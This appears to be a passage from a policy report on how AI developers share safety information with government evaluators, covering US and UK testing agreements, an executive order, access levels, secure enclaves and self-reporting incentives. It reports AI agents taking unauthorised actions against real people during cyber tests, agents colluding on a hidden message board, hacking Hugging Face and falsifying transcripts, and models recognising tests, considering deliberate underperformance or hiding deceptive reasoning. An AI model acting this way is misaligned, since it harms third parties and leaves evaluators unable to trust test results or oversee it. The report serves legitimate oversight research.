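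The vagueness of the Bletchley promises soon caused a dispute. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let AISI test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. AISI gave a more positive account that spring, saying it had tested one frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true if AISI had tested one model early and had only talked with the other companies. Because the promises set no deadline, it was hard to show that any company was late.

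Access widened later in 2024. Pistillo and Stix (2024) report in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute under an agreement between the two governments. That November, AISI announced that the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version before deployment.

By 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested enough models to measure trends. It found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model that could complete a cyber task typically requiring more than ten years of human experience. These results show that AISI had regular access to capable models, but not necessarily before release, because it can run the same tests on models already on sale.

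In autumn 2026, Britain's access came to depend on the US government as well as on the companies. In October, a month after the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, a British minister said that Britain had been given access to the latest models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists whether the American rules restrict such sharing as an unanswered question. A developer that is willing to cooperate with AISI may therefore still delay its access.

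### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements let the institute test the companies' models directly, but Tech Policy Press noted it was unclear whether the institute would ever get the power to enforce them. The institute and the companies also had to work out how the companies could share sensitive information about a model without exposing trade secrets.

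In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Next Web pointed out that the arrangement had no basis in statute and gave the government no power to block a release. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have provided it.

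NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is the best public measure of activity under these agreements. However, the agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST said only that the total included some unreleased models. It did not say how many, how long CAISI had to test each one, or whether any result had changed a developer's plans. The figure shows that developers regularly provide models for testing, but not how candid they are when they do.

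### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second channel alongside CAISI's agreements. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. It told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework that would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
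2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

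The order has two gaps that matter for candid safety information. Coverage depends on cyber ability alone, so a model with dangerous biology capabilities but weak hacking skills would not be covered. The order also provides for access to models but does not mention developers' own test records. An NSA team could spend the full 30 days attacking a model without seeing the results of the developer's earlier attacks on it.

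A White House official said in August that the White House's framework for testing AI models had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

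The clearest evidence about the framework comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit in which Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sought the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis. On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Its list of them includes a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government refused despite reaching an agreement with the non-profit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

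The framework's existence, title, date and length are therefore documented, but its terms are not. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) sets out what a developer, a customer or a member of Congress would need to know. The table combines her questions with Conner's question about foreign governments.

| Question | What the order provides | What the public had not learned by November 2026 |
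|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA director decides, using classified cyber tests | The threshold, and the evidence needed to meet it |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When the period starts, whether it can grow, and what happens when it ends |
| Who gets early access? | The developer and the government choose together | The names and the criteria |
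| Can a developer challenge a decision? | Nothing | Whether any appeal exists |
| What will the public hear? | Nothing | Whether the government will publish outcomes |
| May foreign evaluators test the model? | Nothing | Whether the framework restricts this |

De Mooy accepts that the technical tests should stay secret, but argues that the threshold for review doesn't have to be. The US government has long published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that trigger export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. With a public threshold, a developer could predict before it finished training a model whether the government would want to review it.

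### Is the framework voluntary in name only?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner argues that developers have no real choice. Much of the argument rests on the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concludes that a company that had seen what happened to Anthropic could hardly treat the next request as optional.

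Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, also calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much permanent machinery it creates. De Mooy thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying, but she adds that an executive order cannot by itself create new mandatory rules. Unless it invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, the government would have to rely on incentives, such as letting companies advertise that a model had passed government review.

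There is strong evidence that the administration influenced when OpenAI released a model, since OpenAI said so itself. The evidence about the framework is weaker, because these events all took place before the government finished it. They show what officials could do to a developer without any framework. Conner also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

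Under this kind of pressure, a developer that fears retaliation will probably give evaluators its model. But if it believes that a bad result could delay its launch for weeks, it has more reason to withhold its own bad results. In the cheap-talk example, this would increase the bias, which makes a developer's statements less informative.

### Whether developers have kept their promises

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, one of which was to share information about risks with governments and each other. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator,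 480 scores in all. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%. Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing information with government. All 16 got credit for belonging to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks.

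A zero in this study means Wang and colleagues found no public proof. The company might have briefed officials in private, and it had never promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. A point can also overstate what a company did, since OpenAI and Anthropic earned theirs by signing the August 2024 agreements, regardless of what they later disclosed. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would presumably earn the point for the May 2026 agreements.

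*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, used 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

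One criterion was how firmly a developer commits to sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body whenever a model needed more protection than the company's standard level. Seven of the 12 developers scored 25% or less, some because they wrote only that they "may" or "aim to" share information. Google DeepMind, which scored 50%, "aims" to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a material risk to public safety. The company would judge for itself whether the risk was material and which authorities were appropriate.

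OpenAI scored 10% because its framework did not clearly state what it would tell the government. It was still one of only two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with government, because they gave credit for a signed agreement to let the government test models, which OpenAI had.

Developers can also weaken these promises at any time. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August it had changed its framework to say that it "may" do so, and had removed a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Stelling and colleagues stress that they graded documents, and that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

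Late or missing safety reports are easier to verify. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the model's *system card*, which describes its safety tests, on 8 August, nearly three months later. Pistillo and Stix cite this delay but note that the card for OpenAI's next major model, o1-preview, came out on the day of release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

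The GPT-4.1 case shows how much depends on definitions that the developer applies to itself. The GPT-4o card came out three months after the model's release, which frustrated outsiders but was hard to call a breach because there was no deadline. Pistillo and Stix found that none of the main voluntary codes before the international pledge required a developer to share information about dangerous abilities before deployment. A late public report also doesn't prove that a government evaluator was kept waiting, since a developer may brief officials privately and publish later.

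### Proposals for what to share, and when

Two proposals aim to replace general promises with a list of what developers should share and a timetable for sharing it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published the earlier one, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, in the week of the first early-access pledges. After interviewing officials, researchers and developers' staff, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a pilot in which developers would voluntarily send the government a "training run report" on each of their most powerful new models.

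A report would describe the computing power used, the model's intended uses and the people involved in testing it, and would give a full account of every evaluation the developer had run, with the results. Ideally, the government would receive a first version at least a month before training began and a fuller one at least a month before release. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access to a model could not replace such reports. Developers run some tests that the government lacks the skill to repeat, some facts about a model cannot be learned by using it, and the government can receive a report before the model exists.

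The full account of evaluations that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed would prevent the selective reporting in the earlier example, where a developer runs a test eight times and submits the best three results, provided that the developer told the truth about the other five. A report before training would also alert officials to models that the company does not plan to sell. The pilot was designed to be cheap for the government, with one policy manager and two technical experts. Its main weakness, which they raised themselves, is that it gives developers an incentive not to test. They suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

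Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built their proposal on the pledge that the British parliamentarians later invoked. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised that if details were too sensitive to publish, they would share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". To specify what this meant, Pistillo and Stix proposed breaking each dangerous ability into the simpler skills it depends on, which they call *precursory capabilities*, and arranging these in zones that lead up to a red line. Monitoring the simpler skills would give evaluators a warning long before a model reached the red line.

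Their worked example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model must be able to reason about others' ability to affect it before it can reason about undermining its overseers, so the first skill belongs in an earlier zone. Deliberately hiding its abilities during a test belongs in a later one. A developer would tell its national AI safety institute about each skill as soon as an internal test revealed it. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model approached the red line, classifying it if necessary, and would warn its counterparts abroad if they could keep the information secure.

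Pistillo and Stix preferred that developers send warnings to safety institutes, partly because most institutes are not regulators, which should make developers less afraid that an admission will be used against them. For the EU AI Office, which can impose fines, they suggested separating the staff who receive warnings from those who enforce the law, or offering leniency to companies that come forward.

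Early warnings could be easier for developers to share than a finding that a model is already dangerous, because a precursory capability is no reason to cancel a launch. That benefit depends on developers and governments agreeing in advance on the steps that lead to a dangerous ability, and a model might reach one by a route nobody had mapped. The scheme also relies on developers' own tests, so a company that never looks for a precursory capability has nothing to report. An evaluator would need the full account of evaluations in the GovAI proposal to notice that gap, so the two schemes would work better together.

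### When voluntary access works

Developers have been most willing to grant access when it requires little of them, as with Britain's tests through a chat interface, and gives them something in return, such as CAISI's knowledge of classified threats. Wide participation also encourages others to join. Once every major American developer had signed an agreement, a refusal would have looked suspicious, much as silence does in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. But this pressure applies only to what outsiders can see, such as whether xAI has an agreement with CAISI. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether xAI has disclosed any failed tests.

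Voluntary access is least reliable when an honest answer would delay a valuable launch. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a request from another government or a dispute between a company and its own government. It also leaves out developers that never sign an agreement. China's DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not among the five companies with American agreements, so CAISI can count on testing their models only after release. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model may also hesitate to complain about late access to the current one, which makes failures harder for the public to see.

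Better agreements could fix some of this without a new law. They could set a minimum notice period and require the developer to explain how the version under test differs from the one it will release and to list every relevant evaluation it has run. Developers have already accepted more specific commitments. Under an accord with the White House, for instance, several agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the developer would write the list of evaluations itself, so an evaluator would need some way to check that it was complete.

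## How an evaluator can check a developer's claims

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a nerve agent. If nobody else can test the model, the developer risks little by lying. But an evaluator who can send the model a few thousand dangerous requests will probably expose a false claim, which gives the developer a reason to make only claims that will hold up under testing. The evaluator only needs to catch false claims often enough that a developer would expect to lose more than it gains by lying.

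Access to the model helps an evaluator check only claims about the model. To check a claim about what the developer did, such as "We ran this test once, and here is the result," the evaluator needs records or witnesses.

### From the public interface to the weights

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the kinds of access an evaluator can have against the risks to the developer, and rates each combination as low, medium or high. For the paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. They call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, which covers only private evaluators. The ratings are still useful here because a government tester who handles the same parts of a model creates many of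 the same risks.

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses the *public interface*, typing requests and reading answers as a customer would. This is enough to test claims about how the released product behaves, and a single dangerous answer can disprove the claim that "the model always refuses". But a refusal is ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge or a filter may have blocked the answer. The risk to the developer is fairly small, although someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a rival model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this.

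A *model with reduced safeguards* lets an evaluator distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal caused by safeguards. If it still can't explain how to culture a pathogen, the claim that it lacks the ability becomes more believable. The evaluator also needs the protected version to test whether the safeguards work. The developer risks giving an outsider access to an unprotected model if a password is stolen.

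*Fine-tuning* means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses. Safety training may stop a model from answering certain questions without removing the underlying knowledge, and a little extra training can bring the answers back. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to test whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. But the evaluator's examples may teach the model something new, so a dangerous answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove the ability was there before. Fine-tuning also requires the developer to let an outsider alter a copy of its model, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the riskiest kind of access.

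An evaluator can use a developer's internal records and staff to learn things that testing cannot reveal: how many times the developer ran a test, who ran it, what failed, and which models only its employees use. These sources cannot show that the tests were good, and the evaluator still has to determine whether the records are complete.

Finally, an evaluator with the *weights* can run any test it likes without the developer watching, and can examine what happens inside the model as it answers. According to research cited by Hurel and colleagues, outputs alone can mislead a tester about why a model answered as it did. But the weights contain nothing about past incidents, release plans or the developer's other models. They are also the worst thing to lose, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model,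 including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

The table gives some of the RUSI ratings. A dash means that the matrix lists no risk for that combination.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Copying how it was built | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put requests to the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
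| See test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Read the weights and other internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Alter the model, including by fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that querying a model and seeing its test results are the two least risky kinds of access overall. Yet developers' agreements with governments provide for access to models and mostly leave out test records. If the ratings are roughly right, security is not a strong reason to omit them. A leaked list of known weaknesses would help attackers, which explains the "high" in the last column, but an evaluator could read such a list on the developer's premises. Liability and embarrassment seem likelier reasons, and the matrix doesn't measure either.

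### What deeper access produced in 2025

AISI and CAISI had much more access than the public when they worked on safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. From May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would fix it, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

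In July CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It learned otherwise only after more work, when its team combined the flaws with another kind of attack and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI a range of models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with the scores its filters assigned to requests. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also lists "documented vulnerabilities" among the material the company shared. These are weaknesses Anthropic had already found, which an outside tester might have taken weeks to rediscover or missed. One attack that the evaluators developed led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards,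 because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks.

Both accounts come from the developers, who chose what to include. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of safeguards, but refers readers to the developers for the rest. Neither developer said how many weaknesses remained. Developers also benefit from better filters, so this work is weaker evidence of what they would share if the answer might stop a launch.

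### When the evaluator doesn't try hard enough

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the elicitation was weak. In July 2026 AISI warned that tests using little computing power can understate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that people should read any result alongside the computing power used to get it (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

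The remedy is to spend more on testing and to publish the effort along with the score. If a model solves 20% of tasks on a small budget and 40% on a budget ten times larger, the evaluator knows it hasn't reached the model's limit. If the developer reported 20%, the evaluator also has grounds to ask how hard the developer tried. But no amount of testing can prove that a model lacks an ability. Customers will have months to find abilities the evaluator missed, and some will use methods that didn't exist when it ran its tests.

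Trying harder to find out what a model can do can also be dangerous. In late July 2026 AISI was testing agents on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to reach a target such as a protected file. To see what the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

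| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The tests show that these models can behave this way without anyone telling them to, which no written assurance from a developer could have settled. The figures don't show that Mythos 5 is several times more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, AISI had also set the task up wrongly, and the agent believed that no legitimate solution existed.

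AISI's own checks were imperfect too. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual traffic, and AISI shut everything down within about an hour. OpenAI says that AISI told it about the problem on 3 August, six days after the discovery, and OpenAI wants clearer rules on notification. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It hopes to keep its tests realistic, although real attackers will not face these limits.

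### When the released model is a different one

An evaluator can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it is the version the developer promised. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes this point about AI services that run on the provider's own computers, where attacks can expose faults but can't confirm which version is answering.

One remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a model's weights and changes if any weight changes. The developer supplies the fingerprint of the model under test and later supplies the fingerprint of the model it sells. If the two match, the weights are the same.

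Matching fingerprints may still mislead, because customers use a system that combines the weights with filters, instructions and tools. The same weights behind a weaker filter make a more dangerous product. A mismatch may mean very little, since a trivial repair changes the fingerprint as completely as a month of retraining. The evaluator also has to know that the second fingerprint came from the model customers are using.

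Testing again after release is simpler. CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent, using early access to learn how the system worked and then attacking the released version. An evaluator that keeps some of its original questions can ask them again and look for changes in the released version. This works without the developer's help, but the public already has the product by then.

### When the developer chooses what to report

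To catch a developer that submits only its best three results out of eight, an evaluator needs a record that the developer didn't select, such as the log of every job that ran on the developer's computers. The evaluator can pick entries at random and ask for the result of each.

METR did something close to this in July and August 2026, after OpenAI invited it to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Many had been given impossible exercises by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those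 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercises were scored. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally, so no test of its public products could have uncovered it.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

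At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they couldn't show what the other agents did. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of them duplicates) from a simple search for every agent that had used the message board. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had parts missing, so together they captured a little over 90% of the activity.

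That is strong evidence about what the agents did on the board. METR was less sure about several other things:

- It could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems itself. It had to ask for data.
- Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR saw were obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.
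- Nobody could read that much text in six days, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had itself taken part in the attack. METR caught it making errors and could not exclude the possibility that it had lied.

OpenAI also had a large say in what the investigation covered. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what this left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went and whether the planned repairs were adequate. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, before the period began, and compromised OpenAI's own systems after it ended. OpenAI's 37-page report covered a longer period, according to Fortune's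 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could state whether anything important was missing. It wrote that nothing important was missing except where the report said so. This is useful because readers learn that a gap exists even if they can't learn what is in it. METR also admitted, as few evaluators have, that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. A government evaluator that depends on goodwill for access would feel the same pressure.

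### When the model recognises a test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it will in use. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) show how much this assumption matters, using a hypothetical coding assistant that may be *misaligned*, meaning that it has aims its developer did not intend. If it is misaligned, it will sometimes write insecure code on purpose. The company initially puts the chance of this at 50%, and it runs 1,000 tests.

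A company might start with a 50% probability that its model is misaligned and then run 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model would misbehave at random on 1% of tasks, its chance of passing every test is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After 1,000 clean results, the probability of misalignment falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model can recognise every test, it will pass them all, so the same results leave the probability at 50%.

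Partial recognition also makes the tests much less informative. Suppose the model recognizes nine in ten tests and behaves well on those. It then misbehaves on only 0.1% of tests, so its chance of passing all 1,000 is about 0.37. The company should still put the probability of misalignment at 0.37 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 27%.

Models sometimes recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which noted that a high score in biology would prevent its release and considered giving wrong answers. It then guessed that this was a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because an agent that takes its surroundings for fiction may do things it would otherwise avoid. AISI could not establish when its agents in July 2026 knew they were dealing with real people.

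Car emissions regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected an official test and switched to a cleaner mode until the test ended. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it with independent road tests, in which they put measuring equipment in the cars and found far higher emissions on ordinary roads.

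The closest equivalent of a road test for an AI model is to sample what it does for real customers, or to build tests out of real work so that nothing identifies them as tests. Both are harder than road-testing a car. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, but an outsider cannot use an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, and records of real use contain customers' private information. A model might also do something dangerous only once in a million conversations, which is harder to catch than pollution that a diesel car emits on every trip.

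Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this works only as long as the reasoning is honest. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning while continuing the behaviour. Interviewing staff may not help either, because a model can learn in training to behave differently when it suspects a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers knew they had written software to cheat emissions tests.

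### Keeping both sides' secrets

Many evaluators keep some or all of their test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the effects of this practice over 40 monthly rounds, with six developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, investors and the media. Language models made the strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules made them in others. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on each test and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that test best matched.

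Keeping the questions private narrowed the gap on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the private questions rewarded. A developer can't memorise the answers to a secret test, but the test may still measure the wrong things, and outsiders can't read the questions to find out. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for others to check. The simulation measured customer satisfaction rather than danger, so it is only a loose guide to safety testing. An evaluator could reduce the risk of measuring the wrong things by showing its secret questions to outside experts with no ties to a developer.

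Keeping test questions private also causes a practical problem. The questions and the model have to be on the same computer during a test, and whoever controls that computer can see both. According to Google DeepMind (2026), traditionally either the evaluator hands over its questions or the developer hands over its model's weights.

A *secure enclave* avoids this. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. *Attestable Audits* (2025) sets out how a test could work:

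1. The enclave starts up and produces a signed statement of exactly what software it is running. Each side compares this with the software they agreed on.
2. The developer encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the evaluator's test goes in the same way.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed record of which model and which test produced it.
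4. The developer can later serve customers from an enclave too, so that they can confirm they are using the model that passed.

The last step addresses the problem of a developer running a different model after release, because the signature comes from the hardware and not from the developer. The evaluator must still trust the chip's manufacturer.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, has tried it on a small scale. Its paper *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic, which used a freely available model in place of Anthropic's own. A later pilot used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions, and Singapore's AI safety institute then did the same. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a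 proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. But Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on sale, and a developer would risk much more by putting its best unreleased model through the same process.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study ways of testing AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality, which fits CAISI's work on classified threats. The agreement covers research and does not commit any developer to letting CAISI test a model this way.

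Testing in an enclave also makes it harder for a developer to fix its model, a drawback that the pilots were too small to show. A developer that sees neither the questions nor the answers learns that its model failed but not how to fix it. OpenAI could strengthen its biological safeguards in 2025 because AISI showed it exactly which attacks had worked. Enclave tests are therefore better suited to a final assessment than to the months of joint work before it.

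A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle remove the need to trust the chip, because it shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. A developer could prove that its model achieved a particular score while keeping the model secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to its weights and training data in a way that hides them and prevents later changes. The developer also proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either and receive a proof with each answer. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that such proofs still take far too much computing power for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

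Enclaves and proofs could also help detect selective reporting, if a developer had to run its official tests in an enclave that counted every attempt. The evaluator would then know whether three clean results came from three runs or from eight. The developer could still run the tests on its own machines first and use the enclave only once it expected to pass, so the evaluator would also need the developer's computing logs.

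## How penalties and legal protection affect reporting

Computing logs and spot checks make it more likely that an evaluator will catch a developer hiding a hazard. That encourages candour only if being caught leaves the developer much worse off than disclosing the hazard would, and for AI developers it often doesn't.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer discovers, a month after launching a model, that a certain wording of a request gets it to plan an attack on a water system. Nobody outside the company knows. The developer can tell the authorities before they find out (*self-reporting*), or keep quiet and hope they don't.

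Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argue in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that someone who has caused harm will report it only if *r* ≤ *p* × *s*, where *r* is what the offender pays after reporting, *p* is the chance that the authorities would find out anyway, and *s* is what the offender pays if they do.

Suppose a developer knows of a hazard in its model that the authorities have a 0.2 chance of finding. If they find it, they fine the developer $50 million and make it withdraw the model, which costs it another $40 million. Concealment therefore has an expected cost of 0.2 × ($50 million + $40 million) = $18 million. If the developer reports the hazard, it pays no fine but has to withdraw the model at once, which costs it $40 million, so a developer that minimizes its expected cost keeps quiet.

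The government in this example already waives the whole fine for anyone who comes forward, but the withdrawal still deters the developer from reporting. To persuade the developer to report, the government would need a fine above 160, a detection rate above 44%, or a response to self-reports that costs the developer less than 18.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | What the developer does |
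|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 0.2 × (50 + 40) = 18 | Conceals |
| Fine rises to 170 | 40 | 0.2 × (170 + 40) = 42 | Reports |
| Detection rises to 45% | 40 | 0.45 × (50 + 40) = 40.5 | Reports |
| Those who report may repair the model for 15 | 15 | 18 | Reports |

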